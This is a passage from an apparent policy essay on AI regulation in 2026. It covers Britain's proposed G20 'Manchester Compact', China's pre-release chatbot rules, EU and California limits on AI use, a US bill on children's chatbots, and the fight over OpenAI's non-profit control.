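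A few members of the public want AI companies to go faster. In September, four paying subscribers to AI chatbots filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, alleging that the companies broke antitrust law by coordinating their slowdown.

### Britain and China

The British government wants rival countries to accept limits together. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the prime minister's office set out Andy Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would promote when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Countries would agree on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 has the advantage of including both America and China, whereas an agreement among democracies would leave China out.

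The compact has no agreed text yet, and it may be delaying a British law. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, and a parliamentary committee called for a bill in September 2026. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that Burnham wants international principles first. A country that fears losing investment has some reason to wait for others, though California did not wait. Britain would also be asking other governments to accept limits that it has not put into its own law.

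China already regulates its AI companies. Before offering a chatbot to the public, a company must normally assess the chatbot's security and register it with the authorities. Under technical guidance from 2024, companies should prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers have to be acceptable. Since September 2025, companies have had to label text, images and sound made by AI. In December 2025, the internet regulator proposed that companion chatbots remind users to take a break after two hours, and that a person take over if a user talks of suicide.

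China's rules weaken the argument that American companies would fall behind if they faced any review before release, since the makers of DeepSeek and Kimi came within months of the frontier while subject to such a review. But the rules exist largely to protect the Communist Party, and the first risk on the list is content that undermines the state. They also apply mainly to services for the public and leave companies free to train more capable models. They are therefore good evidence that AI can advance quickly under regulation, but not that China would agree to slow down.

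### What law and public pressure have changed

| What debate might change | Result by December 2026 | What seems to have done most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone builds it | No major AI power forbids more capable models | |
| When it arrives | Some data centres cancelled or delayed, with a small or unknown effect on AI | Local self-interest |
| What safeguards come with it | Safety frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports in Europe and California | Ethical argument, in a form most companies could accept |
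| What people use it for | Limits on social scoring, children's chatbots and dismissals by AI | Ethical argument, with some help from unions |
| Who controls it | OpenAI's non-profit kept formal control | State officials, after ethical objections |

Attempts to prevent or delay the development of more capable models have aimed for more than they have achieved. Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. In September, Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. OpenAI did pause training that month, but it had its own reasons for doing so.

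Limits on how AI is used have gone furthest where they do not affect rivalry between states. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned governments and companies from scoring people by their social behaviour, and employers from using AI to read workers' emotions in most circumstances. It exempts all military uses, as one would expect if competition decides which limits are possible. California's No Robo Bosses Act, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, prohibits employers from relying on AI alone to discipline or fire workers. He vetoed several other bills that unions wanted, including one to restrict replacing mental health workers with AI.

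Concern for children has united politicians who agree on little else about AI. In April a Senate committee approved Hawley's bill to keep companion chatbots away from minors. The bill had 18 co-sponsors from both parties, and even Cruz introduced a bill on children's use of chatbots the same week. Hawley rejected the idea that AI would develop in only one way and said that a good outcome was "a choice, not an inevitability" (Roll Call, 2026). Parents had described harm to their own children, and nobody could plausibly argue that keeping American teenagers off companion chatbots would give China an advantage.

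The clearest case involving control of a company is OpenAI's. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in December 2024 it proposed ending the non-profit's control of the business. Former employees, charities and several Nobel laureates asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, to intervene. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI said the non-profit would stay in control. Under the final agreement that October, the non-profit appoints the company's directors, and a safety committee can halt the release of a model. Some of the pressure came from a competitor, Musk, who was suing over the plan. The non-profit's control may be weaker than it sounds, because nearly the same people sat on its board and the company's at the time of the agreement.
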